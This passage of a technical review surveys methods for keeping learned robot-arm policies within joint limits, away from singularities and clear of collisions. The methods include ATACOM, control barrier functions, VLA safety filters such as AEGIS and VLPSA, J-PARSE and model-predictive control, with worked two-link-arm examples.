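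For constraints with no known formula, *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict the total future violation from each state. ATACOM then keeps a cautious estimate, the average of the worst predicted outcomes, below a threshold. On a simulated three-joint arm playing air hockey, ATACOM with the learned constraint was safer during training than other constrained methods but learned more slowly. The same test included ATACOM with a hand-written constraint that ignored whether the arm could still stop in time. That version violated limits about as much as an unconstrained policy, so the quality of the constraint matters more than the layer that enforces it.

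The learned version has to enter unsafe states to learn which ones are unsafe, and it can't yet solve the seven-joint task. It is unnecessary for joint limits, because their formulas are known.

### A layer behind large policies

ATACOM can also process the actions of a policy trained without it. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the actions of Octo, an open generalist policy fine-tuned on safe demonstrations of air hockey. Octo alone violated the constraints heavily, and the violations grew with further training. Adding ATACOM eliminated the violations, and Octo scored more often. A later simulated comparison with 500 episodes, in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), again found no violations with ATACOM, but success rates were similar with and without it.

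The second paper also tested π0, a vision-language-action model, on a real Franka Research 3. The team fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations of picking up objects and placing them in a box. The policy output joint speeds at 15 Hz, while ATACOM recomputed its terms at 60 Hz, because the arm moves noticeably between two outputs of the policy. The constraints covered joint positions, the edges of the workspace and boxes drawn around obstacles. Each joint-limit constraint had the form

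((q − q_mid)/h)² − 1 ≤ 0

where q_mid is the middle of the joint's range and h is half its width.

Every successful run with the layer was safe. Without it, the robot often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. Success rates were similar on average, but slightly higher with the layer in the easiest task and slightly lower in the other two. Successful runs took 25 s on average with the layer and 23 s without. Most of the delay came from picking up a ball next to a large box, where the time rose from 23 to 30 s.

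The reported violations were collisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about joint limits, even though ATACOM enforced them, and none about singularities. π0 commanded the joints directly, but Octo output hand velocities, which software converted to joint speeds before ATACOM received them. ATACOM would treat a spike in joint speed from that conversion as an ordinary command. The 21 air-hockey constraints don't include joint speed, so ATACOM would reduce the spike only if the spike also drove the arm towards one of the other limits.

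None of these experiments constrained the manipulability index, but an engineer could add a constraint that keeps it above a threshold, because the index has continuous derivatives away from singularities.

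## Correcting actions at run time with safety filters

ATACOM reshapes every action a policy outputs, including those that carry no risk. A safety filter instead changes only actions that would violate a stated constraint, making the smallest correction that satisfies it.

Safety filters are attractive because they leave the policy unchanged. A large policy is too complex to verify, and any verification would no longer hold after the next round of training. A filter consists of a few formulas and a small optimisation, so engineers can analyse it once and reuse it with every policy that outputs the same kind of action. *VLSA*, which proposes such a filter for vision-language-action models, adds that retraining these models for safety requires a great deal of computation, as well as safe real-world data that is expensive to collect.

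A drawback of safety filters is that they enforce only the constraints their designers specify. Control engineers have worked out detailed constraints for joint limits and singularities, but recent filters for VLAs use collision constraints instead.

### The barrier condition

Let h(x) be a function of the arm's state x that is positive where the arm is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For a single joint, h could be the travel left before the stop. The function is a control barrier function (CBF) if, everywhere in the safe set, at least one available command u satisfies

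ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

where the gain γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, the right-hand side is a large negative number and rules out very little. On the boundary h is zero, so h may not decrease at all.

If the condition holds at all times, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so an arm that starts in the safe set stays there, a property called forward invariance. With γ = 5 per second, the margin can shrink by at most 63% in any 0.2 s. If a disturbance pushes h below zero, the condition forces h to rise, which moves the arm back toward the safe set. Many papers replace γh with a more general increasing function α(h) that is zero at h = 0.

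For a system of the form ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, the derivative ḣ is linear in the command. The filter can therefore find its correction with a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation fast enough to solve at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −γ h(x)

Here u_π is the policy's action, and each further constraint adds one line to the problem. If the commands are joint speeds and there is only one constraint, the filter doesn't even need a solver:

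q̇ = q̇_π + k ∇h, with k = max(0, −(∇h·q̇_π + γh) / ‖∇h‖²)

When the policy's action already satisfies the condition, k is zero. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies it, in the direction that increases h fastest.

### Joint limits, with speed and torque commands

For the upper limit of a joint, h = q_max − q and ḣ = −q̇, so the condition becomes

q̇ ≤ γ (q_max − q)

This is the same limit on approach speed that Liu and colleagues added to ATACOM. With γ = 5, a joint 0.1 rad from its stop may move towards it at up to 0.5 rad/s and away from it at any speed. A seven-joint arm needs 14 of these barriers, one for each end of each joint's range.

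The condition doesn't work in this form when the filter commands torques. A torque changes a joint's acceleration, and its speed only follows later, so ḣ doesn't contain the command and the filter has nothing to adjust. The relative degree of a barrier is the number of times one has to differentiate h before the command appears. For a joint limit it is one with speed commands and two with torque commands. The usual remedy builds a second barrier from the first:

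h₂ = ḣ + γ₁h, with the condition ḣ₂ ≥ −γ₂h₂

Keeping h₂ non-negative keeps ḣ ≥ −γ₁h, which in turn keeps the joint within its range. Written out for the upper limit, the condition is

q̈ ≤ γ₁γ₂ (q_max − q) − (γ₁ + γ₂) q̇

The guarantee holds only if h and h₂ are both non-negative at the start, so it does not cover a joint that starts inside its range but is already moving too fast towards its stop.

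*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) sets both gains to 10. A joint moving at 1 rad/s that is 0.1 rad from its stop then has to brake at 10 rad/s², which is the limit for a Franka Research 3. At 2 rad/s and 0.2 rad from the stop, it would have to brake at 20 rad/s², twice the limit. An engineer can add motor limits to the QP, but the QP may then have no solution, so the gains have to suit the motors.

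### A barrier around singularities

Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control*, build a barrier from the manipulability index w:

h(q) = w(q) − ε

where ε is the lowest index the designer will accept. Its rate of change is ḣ = ∇w·q̇, and the components of the gradient are

∂w/∂qᵢ = w · trace( (∂J/∂qᵢ) J⁺ )

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the derivatives of J follow from the arm's geometry. With joint-speed commands, the filter's constraint is ∇w·q̇ ≥ −γ(w − ε). With torque commands, the relative degree is again two, so Kurtz and colleagues differentiate once more and require ḧ ≥ −k₁h − k₂ḣ. They choose the gains k₁ and k₂ so that h can approach zero without crossing it.

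Unlike a tighter joint limit, this single barrier covers the wrist, elbow and shoulder singularities of a six-axis arm.

For a given arm, an engineer can work backwards from the joint-speed limit to a suitable ε. The largest singular value of the two-link arm never exceeds √5, or about 2.24. If w stays above 0.1, the smallest singular value therefore stays above about 0.045, and a hand command of 0.1 m/s never needs a combined joint speed of more than about 2.2 rad/s.

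Kurtz and colleagues' claim that some acceleration always satisfies their condition is not quite right, because it assumes that the gradient of w is never zero. The gradient vanishes wherever w peaks, which on the two-link arm is at an elbow angle of 90°, and no acceleration can influence ḧ there. With k₁ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the condition would fail only if the elbow passed 90° at more than 9.5 rad/s, so this error hardly matters in practice, and their assumption of unlimited motor torque matters more.

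Forghani and colleagues replace w with the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, which is the square of the smallest singular value, so that only the worst direction counts. On the two-link arm, setting ε to 0.1 keeps the elbow bent by at least 42° with the eigenvalue, but only by at least 5.7° with w. One disadvantage of the eigenvalue is that it may have no derivative where two eigenvalues are equal, while w is smooth wherever it is positive.

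For mechanisms with unwieldy formulas, Forghani and colleagues sample the ill-conditioned configurations in advance and have the filter avoid them like physical obstacles. They simulated this for a magnetically steered surgical needle, whose configuration has three dimensions. A six-joint arm would need far more samples.

### What the filter should minimise

The two-link arm shows why the QP's objective matters as much as its constraint. As in the previous section, the elbow is bent at 10° and the policy commands the hand to move outward at 0.1 m/s.

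Let ε = 0.1 and γ = 5 per second. The index is sin 10° = 0.174, so h = 0.074. Since ḣ = q̇2 cos q2, the condition is

q̇2 ≥ −5 × 0.074 / cos 10° ≈ −0.37 rad/s

The constraint lets the elbow straighten at no more than a third of the speed the command requires. It doesn't involve the shoulder, so the shoulder's speed depends entirely on the objective. The table gives the result for two common objectives. A negative outward speed means the hand moves inward.

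| Objective | Shoulder (rad/s) | Elbow (rad/s) | Hand, outward (m/s) | Hand, sideways (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.57 | −1.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Smallest change in joint speeds | 0.57 | −0.37 | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Smallest error in hand velocity | 0.18 | −0.37 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

A filter that minimises the change in joint speeds slows the elbow and leaves the shoulder's speed unchanged, so the hand swings sideways, much as it did when the elbow stopped at a joint limit. The hand moves at more than seven times the commanded speed, nearly at right angles to the intended direction, and drifts slightly inward. This motion satisfies the barrier constraint but could still endanger someone standing beside the arm.

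A filter that minimises hand error slows both joints together, and the hand continues outward at a third of the commanded speed. If the command persists, the elbow straightens to 6.1° after half a second and approaches 5.7° without passing it. With damped least squares, the elbow would keep straightening. An inward command raises the index, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

Minimising hand error isn't enough for an arm with a spare joint. The QP would then be indifferent to any motion that leaves the hand still, and it could swing the elbow for no reason. Morton and Pavone therefore minimise the sum of two terms:

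‖W_o J (q̇ − q̇_π)‖² + ‖W_j (I − J⁺J)(q̇ − q̇_π)‖²

The first term penalises changes to the hand's motion, and the second penalises changes to joint motion that leaves the hand still. W_o and W_j are weights. With torque commands, the QP compares accelerations instead of velocities. The formula needs only a nominal joint velocity, so it also works for policies that command the joints directly.

### Tests of singularity barriers

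Morton and Pavone simulated a seven-joint Franka Panda with 168 barriers at once. One kept the arm away from singularities and 14 kept its joints within their limits. Six kept the hand inside a box, 21 prevented collisions, and 126 kept the rest of the arm inside a permitted region. An operator steered the hand towards the boundary of each constraint, and the arm crossed none of them.

On a small desktop computer, the complete filter ran at about 3.2 kHz with speed commands and 1.9 kHz with torque commands and full dynamics. The singularity barrier alone ran at 10.7 kHz, slower than all 14 joint-limit barriers together at 13.4 kHz, presumably because its gradient takes longer to compute. Both rates are much higher than the rate at which any large policy produces actions, so computing time is not a reason to leave these barriers out.

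With so many constraints, the QP sometimes has no solution, so Morton and Pavone let it violate constraints for a large penalty. They say this enforces safety but does not guarantee it. They also note that bounds on joint speed or torque remove the formal guarantee unless the barriers account for those bounds. In a test with fast motions, the version with speed commands kept the hand in its permitted region but requested speeds that the motors could not reach in time, and the hand left its straight path. The torque version kept the hand on the path and in the region.

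Forghani and colleagues added their eigenvalue barrier to the two-link simulation mentioned in the first section. The filter reduced spikes in joint speed by a factor of about 70 at the shoulder and 100 at the elbow, compared with a controller that used the plain pseudoinverse. That controller is a weak baseline, since damping alone reduced the elbow's speed by a factor of more than 100 in the first section's example. The stronger argument for the barrier is that it keeps the arm in a posture from which it can move in every direction. Their simulation included no limits on joint speed, and they note that such limits could leave the filter without a solution.

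Kurtz and colleagues wanted to keep a second property, passivity. A passive robot can't generate energy in its interaction with the surroundings, so the energy stored in its tracking error grows only if something outside does work on it. This matters for contact with people, because for any controller without this property there is some passive object or environment that makes the combined system unstable. They measure the stored energy as

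V = ½ ėᵀΛė + ½ eᵀK e

where e is the difference between the hand's pose and its reference, Λ is the arm's inertia as felt at the hand, and K is the stiffness of a virtual spring. Without outside forces, V must not increase.

An ordinary safety filter can break this rule. If the reference keeps moving outward while the filter holds the arm back, the virtual spring stretches and stores energy. Kurtz and colleagues let their QP alter the reference as well as the torques, so the reference slows down with the arm. They prove that some change to the reference always satisfies the passivity condition, so the two requirements can't conflict.

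They tested the controller on a simulated seven-joint Kinova Gen3 with a target beyond its reach and ε = 0.03. The plain passive controller came close to a singularity several times and made extreme motions. Damping kept the arm out of singularities, but V increased at times. An ordinary QP with the singularity barrier kept w above 0.03 but also let V increase. Only the version that could alter the reference met both requirements. A policy that outputs hand targets could replace the reference controller in this design, but nobody has reported trying it.

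A recent variant avoids the second derivative. Woolfrey (2026), in *Simultaneous Force and Motion Control in Generalised Coordinates*, subtracts the arm's kinetic energy from the barrier:

h = α (w − w_min) − ½ q̇ᵀM q̇

where M is the arm's mass matrix and α is a constant. The kinetic energy depends on joint speed, so the first derivative of h already contains the acceleration. The barrier also has a simple physical meaning, which is that the arm has to slow down as its index falls.

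In simulation, a KUKA iiwa pressed against a wall with a force of 10 N while its hand followed a path. Woolfrey deliberately used the arm's spare motion to drive it towards singularities and joint limits. A classical controller repeatedly ran into the limits of joints 1, 2 and 5 and lost contact with the wall several times. The QP controller stayed within the limits and kept its index high. When joint 7 reached its limit near the end, the QP controller lost some accuracy in the hand's orientation but maintained the contact force.

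Woolfrey's bound on joint position accounts for only the next time step. At 1,000 steps per second, a joint moving at 2 rad/s would not start braking until it was 0.002 rad from its stop, although it needs 0.2 rad to stop when decelerating at 10 rad/s². The test doesn't expose this weakness because the joints drifted towards their limits. A policy could drive them there at speed, so the braking calculation by Kiemel and Kröger or a barrier with a suitable gain would be safer.

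None of these four projects reports a test on a real arm or with a learned policy. The same mathematics applies to a learned policy, since a filter doesn't depend on where its input comes from. But the simulations don't show how well a real arm follows the corrected commands, or what a policy does after a filter corrects its action.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

Filters for VLAs have been tested with learned policies, some on real arms, but they address a different hazard, collisions with obstacles. Most of the results come from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that *VLSA* introduced. It adds obstacles to 16 household manipulation tasks, either next to the target object or in the robot's path, and runs 1,600 episodes. The policy tested is usually π0.5, a successor to π0.

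*VLSA* (December 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the instruction and its view of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. Software locates this object with depth cameras and encloses it and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids. The barrier is the distance between the ellipsoids. The QP adjusts the hand velocity that the VLA commands and takes 0.36 ms per step.

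With translation and rotation enabled, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% for π0.5 alone to 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because collisions had often ruined the task. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect. It also presents videos of two tasks run on a real Franka Panda.

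A filter that locates the obstacle only once, at the start, fails when the obstacle moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single attention head in π0.5 reliably indicates which object the policy is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this signal at every step, treats all other tracked objects as obstacles and runs at 20 Hz. When obstacles moved, collisions occurred in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with a filter that located one obstacle at the start, and 27% with KNOWS. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS had slightly more collisions than the simpler filter, which received the obstacle's identity from the simulator.

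KNOWS also protects only the hand. Park and colleagues state that their filter controls the hand's pose and leaves the joints to another controller, which they treat as a black box. If the QP has no solution, the filter commands no motion.

Two filters from the autumn of 2026 protect the whole arm and any object it holds. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) maps occupied space with cameras and laser scanners. From this map, it computes a smooth barrier by solving Poisson's equation with the value set to zero on every obstacle's surface. The filter applies this barrier to several hundred points on the arm and the held object. Its QP outputs joint velocities directly and follows the VLA's hand trajectory as closely as the barriers allow.

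In Wilkinson and colleagues' SafeLIBERO tests, 91.2% of episodes were free of collisions with their filter, compared with 73.0% with AEGIS and 23.1% with π0.5 alone. But the robot completed only 55.5% of tasks with the filter, compared with 68.1% with AEGIS. About the same share of episodes were both successful and free of collisions, 52.1% with the filter and 54.4% with AEGIS. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter at 150 Hz on a real Franka Research 3 as the robot moved a banana to a bowl through clutter while a person and a ball got in its way. This is the most demanding hardware test of the four filters, although they describe individual runs and give no success rate.

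*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also protects the whole arm, but its QP corrects the VLA's hand command. To predict how a hand command will move the joints, the filter uses the damped pseudoinverse from the first section, scaled to the command's units and duration. It can then express each collision barrier, which depends on the joint positions, as a constraint on the hand command. In simulation, 97.4% of episodes passed a safety check covering all the objects the robot wasn't supposed to touch, compared with 70.9% for AEGIS. The robot both completed the task and passed the check in 59.4% of episodes, compared with 51.1% for AEGIS. Zhen and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on a real arm.

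The percentages from different papers aren't comparable, because each team defined and counted collisions in its own way. The table compares the designs.

| Filter | Corrected command | Protected from collision | Conversion to joint motion | Barrier for joint limits or singularities | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Hand velocity | Hand, against one obstacle | Separate controller | None | Simulation, real Franka Panda |
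| KNOWS | Hand-pose increment | Hand, against all tracked objects except the target | Separate controller | None | Simulation |
| VLPSA | Joint velocity | Whole arm and held object | The filter's QP | None | Simulation, real Franka Research 3 |
| WBAG | Hand-pose increment | Whole arm and held object | Separate controller, which the filter approximates | None | Simulation |

### Where a corrected command can take the arm

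None of the four published QPs contains a barrier for joint position or manipulability. A correction that avoids an obstacle can therefore push the arm towards a joint limit or a singularity, even if the policy's own action would not have.

When the elbow of the two-link arm is bent at 30°, the hand is 68 mm short of full reach. If the policy moves the hand sideways and an obstacle on the shoulder's side of the path forces a detour of 68 mm outward, the arm ends up straight. AEGIS and KNOWS would treat this detour like any other, because their barriers depend only on the hand's pose and the obstacles' positions. Both filters can also change the hand's rotation, and near a wrist singularity a small change may require a large motion of joints 4 and 6.

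The omission also weakens the protection against collisions. The safety proof in *VLSA* assumes that the hand moves as the filter commands. Suppose an obstacle approaches the outstretched hand and the filter commands a retreat towards the shoulder at 100 mm/s. If the elbow is at 1° and the underlying controller uses damped least squares with λ = 0.1, the hand at first retreats at only 0.6 mm/s, as calculated in the first section. A joint at its stop can also block a retreat. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument holds only to the extent that the underlying controller follows the filter's commands.

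In simulation, that other controller is often an operational-space controller, which converts hand commands into joint torques. It multiplies the desired hand acceleration by the arm's inertia as felt at the hand, Λ = (J M⁻¹ Jᵀ)⁻¹, which grows without bound near a singularity. Woolfrey warns that the resulting torques can be large and dangerous. The arm can therefore move violently where it would stall under simple Cartesian impedance control.

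WBAG has more information to work with. If its damped pseudoinverse matches the real controller, the filter can predict that a retreat will stall and look for another direction. But the QP penalizes constraint violations rather than forbidding them, so when it can't meet a collision constraint, it may return a command that violates it. And because the filter corrects only the hand command, it can't move a seven-joint arm's elbow to a better posture while the hand stays still.

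VLPSA behaves differently again. Its QP treats following the hand trajectory as a soft goal, with a price p on falling short. If no obstacle is near and the QP simply prefers small joint speeds, its solution is

q̇ = c a / (‖a‖² + 1/p), with a = JᵀW e

where e is the tracking error, W is a weight matrix and c is the requested rate of improvement. This has the same form as damped least squares with λ² = 1/p. Near a singularity, the arm should therefore stall and not speed up.

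The collision barriers, however, are hard constraints with no damping. With the elbow at 1°, retreating from an obstacle at 0.1 m/s requires at least one joint to turn at 2.9 rad/s or more, above the Franka Research 3's limit of 2.62 rad/s. Wilkinson and colleagues mention that a fast obstacle can require more speed than the robot has, but a slow obstacle can too if the robot is in a badly conditioned posture.

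None of the four papers reports joint positions or the manipulability index during the tests, so it is unknown how often any of this happens. *VLSA* reports that avoiding an obstacle sometimes moved the hand to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to return to the task. This confirms that corrections can lead the arm into unfamiliar postures, but it doesn't show whether those postures were close to a limit.

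Adding the missing barriers would be easiest in VLPSA, which already commands joint velocities. A seven-joint arm needs 14 constraints for its joint limits and one for the index, and VLPSA's filter already handles more than a thousand. WBAG could include the same 15 constraints by expressing the joint velocities through its damped pseudoinverse, as it does for collisions. AEGIS and KNOWS would need either the joint angles and a model of the controller that moves the joints, or a filter at a lower level, which Park and colleagues suggest for protecting the rest of the arm. In each case the designer would also have to decide which constraint to relax when an obstacle and a joint limit together leave no permitted motion.

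## Letting a classical controller carry out the policy's intent

The filters AEGIS and KNOWS correct a hand command and pass it to a separate controller, which computes the joint motion. That controller can handle joint limits and singularities instead. The policy then outputs only a hand motion, and a model-based controller finds the joint motion that achieves it as closely as the arm allows.

Unlike a safety filter, a classical controller computes the joint motion at every step, whether or not a limit is near. The arm needs the controller to turn a hand command into motion, while the filter is optional. Some systems, such as VLPSA, act as both controller and filter.

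### Inverse kinematics with limits

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Night VLA*, fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, to use thermal and depth images as well as ordinary ones. The model outputs a change u in the hand's pose, and a QP finds the joint displacement Δq for a Franka Panda arm:

minimise ‖J(q)Δq − u‖² + λ‖Δq‖² subject to q_min ≤ q + Δq ≤ q_max

Another constraint keeps the arm away from modelled obstacles. The QP computes all of the arm's motion, although Yu and colleagues call it a safety filter. When no constraint is active, it reduces to damped least squares, so the arm slows down near a singularity.

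The QP works better than separate joint bounds when a joint reaches its limit. Suppose the two-link arm's elbow has reached a limit at 10° and the policy commands the hand to move outward at 0.1 m/s. With separate bounds, the elbow stops but the shoulder continues, and the hand swings sideways at 1.1 m/s, as an earlier section showed. The QP chooses both joint speeds together. Because the shoulder alone can hardly move the hand outward, the best solution is to nearly stop the arm, which keeps the hand's speed below 1 cm/s.

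The position constraint covers only the next step, however. As in Woolfrey's controller, a fast joint may therefore start braking too late.

In normal light, the QP raised the full model's success rate from 72% to 82% at picking the hot or cold one of two identical bottles, and from 74% to 78% at digging up a buried object, with 50 trials behind each figure. In a third test, where a mirror showed a false target, successes rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. This gain is hard to interpret because the team scored the policy's first predicted movement and counted every blocked action as a failure, so a QP that acts after the prediction should not have been able to raise the score. All three tests involved obstacles or workspace boundaries, and none isolated the effect of the joint limits or the damping.

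Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, apply their constraints to a short trajectory. Their system, iKinQP-RL, works as follows:

1. It clips the policy's output and adds it to the current joint positions to obtain a target.
2. It plans a half-second path that comes to rest at the target, with a point every 0.05 s.
3. A QP corrects each point to respect the limits on joint position and speed and to stay at least 15 mm from obstacles.
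4. The robot executes the first seven points and queries the policy again.

One study tested a quadratic program (QP) on a simulated seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm that had learned to carry an object across a table, then added a block that had not been there during training. Without the QP, the arm collided in 100% of episodes when the block stood directly in the way, 86% when it partly blocked the path and 32% when it was far away. With the QP, there were no collisions. Task success fell from 100% to 83% with the block directly in the way and stayed at 100% in the other two cases. The software also accepts hand poses, but the policy in this study output joint displacements, so the results provide no evidence about singularities.

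### Entering and leaving a singularity

Many controllers deal with singularities by keeping the arm out of them. *J-PARSE* (Guptasarma, Strong and colleagues, 2025) describes three common examples. The open-source package MoveIt Servo slows the hand to a stop before a singularity, and the UFactory xArm's controller stops it abruptly. The Kinova Gen3's controller lets the hand deviate from its path by an amount the user can't set. Stopping early reduces the arm's reach by ruling out poses like the straight elbow a person uses when stretching for a shelf.

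J-PARSE instead lets the arm enter a singularity slowly and leave it again. At each control step, it does the following:

1. It decomposes the Jacobian into the axes of the velocity ellipsoid, each with its singular value σ.
2. It computes a threshold b = γσ_max, where σ_max is the largest singular value and γ is a constant such as 0.1. An axis with σ below b counts as a singular direction.
3. It leaves the command unchanged along the well-conditioned axes and multiplies it by σ/b along each singular direction.
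4. It raises every singular value below b to b and uses the inverse of the resulting matrix, the "safety Jacobian", to compute the joint speeds.

The command is therefore multiplied by 1/σ along a well-conditioned direction, as in an exact inverse, and by σ/b² along a singular direction, which falls to zero at the singularity. Guptasarma and colleagues confirmed in simulation that both changes are necessary. With the safety Jacobian alone, the joints turned too fast. With the singular components removed entirely, the arm was stable but didn't reach its targets.

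The multiplier never exceeds 1/b, so an engineer can choose γ from the robot's speed limit. If the hand command never exceeds v_max and the combined joint speed must stay below q̇_max, γ has to be at least v_max/(σ_max q̇_max), using the smallest value of σ_max in the workspace. This is easier than tuning a threshold on the manipulability index. But γ is a threshold on the inverse of the condition number, so its meaning still depends on the Jacobian's units.

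The table compares J-PARSE with constant damping on the two-link arm, for an inward command of 100 mm/s. The damping factor λ and the threshold b are both 0.1.

| Elbow angle | Hand speed with damping | Hand speed with J-PARSE |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 72 mm/s | 100 mm/s |
| 10° | 38 mm/s | 61 mm/s |
| 1° | 0.6 mm/s | 0.6 mm/s |

J-PARSE is exact until the elbow is within about 13° of straight, while damping already reduces speed at 20°. The drawback is that the highest joint speed J-PARSE can command is twice that of damping. Very close to the singularity, the two formulas are practically the same, so both methods stall there.

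An exactly straight arm would not move at all. Guptasarma and colleagues rely on computed singular values never being exactly zero, so the arm starts with a tiny motion that grows. With the settings in the table, an elbow bent by 10⁻¹⁰ rad would take about five seconds to reach 10°. Rounding errors could also determine whether the elbow bends up or down. For arms with a spare joint, they therefore add a null-space term that pulls the arm towards a preferred posture.

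The team simulated the two-link arm leaving such a posture and compared J-PARSE with adaptive damping based on the manipulability index. They had tuned three versions of the adaptive method to match J-PARSE on the way into the singularity. On the way out, all three commanded joint speeds of around 8,000 rad/s. Constant damping can't produce such a spike, but in their tests on a simulated seven-joint xArm7, strong damping left the hand short of targets far from any singularity. The null-space term probably contributed, since a damped inverse no longer cancels that term's effect on the hand.

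On a real xArm7, the team alternated between targets inside and outside the arm's reach. The arm stretched towards each unreachable target, stopped as close as it could and came back. With hand commands capped at 0.1, joint speed peaked at 0.70 rad/s, well below the recommended maximum of 3.14 rad/s. In other tests, a real Kinova Gen3 and a simulated PUMA 560 passed through singularities inside their workspaces, including the PUMA's wrist singularity.

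The team also trained a diffusion policy on demonstrations an operator gave through J-PARSE. During a pick-and-place task, the policy produced hand velocities and J-PARSE converted them to joint speeds. *Human-Like Redundancy Resolution for Real-Time Bimanual Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) adapts the method to both wrists of a humanoid at once.

J-PARSE doesn't handle joint limits or collisions, which Guptasarma and colleagues leave to future work. Its stability proof assumes that the robot encounters neither. A robot using J-PARSE still needs a separate safeguard for joint limits. If that safeguard changed one joint's speed after J-PARSE had computed it, it would again push the hand off its path.

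### Looking ahead

The controllers of Yu et al. and Guptasarma et al. account only for the current step. Model-predictive control (MPC) simulates possible motions over a short horizon, executes the beginning of the best one, and then repeats. It can therefore adjust the motion before the arm reaches a joint limit or singularity.

In *STORM*, Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2021) built such a controller for a Franka Panda. It samples several hundred sequences of joint accelerations, typically 30 steps long, and computes the resulting joint and hand motions on a graphics processor. It then averages the sequences, weighting low-cost ones much more heavily. It computes each new command in less than 8 ms.

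The cost adds up several weighted terms. The main one is the hand's distance from its target pose. For joint limits, the cost is zero in the middle 80% of a joint's range and grows with distance into the outer 10% at either end. For singularities, it is

c = 1 − w if w < k, and 0 otherwise

where w is the manipulability index and k a threshold. The learned policy of Rana and colleagues averaged an index of about 0.08 on the same type of arm. At such values, this cost jumps from 0 to more than 0.9 at the threshold and then hardly rises. A method that follows gradients would get little guidance from it. A sampling method can use it as long as some of the sampled motions leave the region within the horizon.

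Another term penalises joint speeds from which the arm could not stop before the horizon ends. It has the same purpose as the braking trajectory that Kiemel and Kröger keep in reserve, but because it is a penalty, other terms can outweigh it.

In simulation, the arm violated its joint limits for 1,624 time steps when the controller gave no weight to avoiding this, 218 at a weight of 50, 49 at 100 and none at 500 or more. Increasing the weight on manipulability at first made the hand more accurate, because an arm in a good posture can turn its hand more freely, but beyond a certain weight the position error grew again.

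Looking ahead also came with lower precision. STORM's median position error was 4.8 mm, compared with 0.07 mm for a one-step controller by Haviland and Corke that also maximises manipulability. Bhardwaj and colleagues blame the error on their low-level torque controller, which they had not tuned extensively. But one of the six test poses required a large turn of the hand, and STORM reached it while the one-step controller repeatedly drove the arm into itself.

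On the real arm, STORM followed a handheld ball between thin walls and stopped the arm short when its elbow would have hit a wall. A camera supplied the targets in these tests. A learned policy could supply them the same way, but the experiments didn't include one.

### Specifying the whole arm

When a policy outputs only a hand pose, the controller has to place a seven-joint arm's elbow without knowing what the task requires. *Kinematics-Aware Diffusion Policy with Consistent 3D Observation and Action Space* gives the controller more information. The policy, KADP, predicts the positions of eight points, six along a Franka Panda's arm and two on its gripper. A solver then finds the joint positions q that bring the arm closest to them:

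minimise ‖Λ(F(q) − A)‖² subject to q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

Here A contains the predicted points, F(q) gives their positions for joint positions q, and Λ sets the weight of each point.

The extra points also make the conversion better conditioned, although the paper doesn't discuss this. When the two-link arm is straight, the smallest singular value of the hand's Jacobian is zero. If the target also includes the elbow's position, the smallest singular value of the combined matrix is 0.41, so a 1 mm error in the points changes the joints by at most about 0.0024 rad. The hand still can't move outward, but small errors no longer cause large joint motions. At a wrist singularity, this only works if one of the points is on the links between the two aligned joints and away from their common axis.

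KADP averaged 64.3% success on eight simulated tasks after training on 20 demonstrations per task. Otherwise identical policies averaged 40.2% when predicting hand poses, 42.8% when predicting joint positions, and 44.7% when predicting Mazzaglia and colleagues' combination of a hand pose and the base joint. KADP closed a microwave door in 87.3% of episodes, while the hand-pose policy did so in 6.7%, mostly because it predicted poses the arm couldn't take.

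In a real-world test, a robot arm had to place a cube deep inside a narrow cabinet, which required nearly the whole arm to stay horizontal. KADP succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, the joint-position policy in 7 and the hand-pose policy in 1. The hand-pose policy often predicted a suitable hand position, but the arm hit the top of the cabinet.

These gains come partly from easier learning, because the policy receives the scene as a cloud of 3D points, which makes points easier to predict than joint angles. KADP is more closely tied to one arm than a hand-pose policy is, since another robot would have its joints in different places.

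### Smoothing the motion between decisions

A controller can also fill in smooth motion between a policy's joint commands. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Jerk-Bounded Trajectory Generator* (Alizadeh Kolagar, Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2024) does this for a simulated heavy-duty crane arm, which vibrates easily if its commands change abruptly. A reinforcement-learned policy chooses joint speeds 20 times a second. A trajectory generator connects each speed to the next with a smooth curve, computed at 1,000 points per second, and a low-level controller tracks the curve.

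As in Kiemel and Kröger's method, the software maps the policy's output onto a permitted range of joint speeds. The joint can reach any speed in this range within 50 ms and still stop before its position limit. Alizadeh Kolagar and colleagues compute the stopping speeds in advance for every distance from the limit, which saves time during training.

The joints have a maximum speed of 0.15 m/s, an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and a jerk limit of 100 m/s³. A joint needs about 12 mm to stop from full speed. Within one decision, its speed can change by at most 0.034 m/s. Without the jerk limit it could change by 0.05 m/s, so the limit makes the arm nearly a third less responsive. The loss is this large because each curve has to start and end with zero acceleration.

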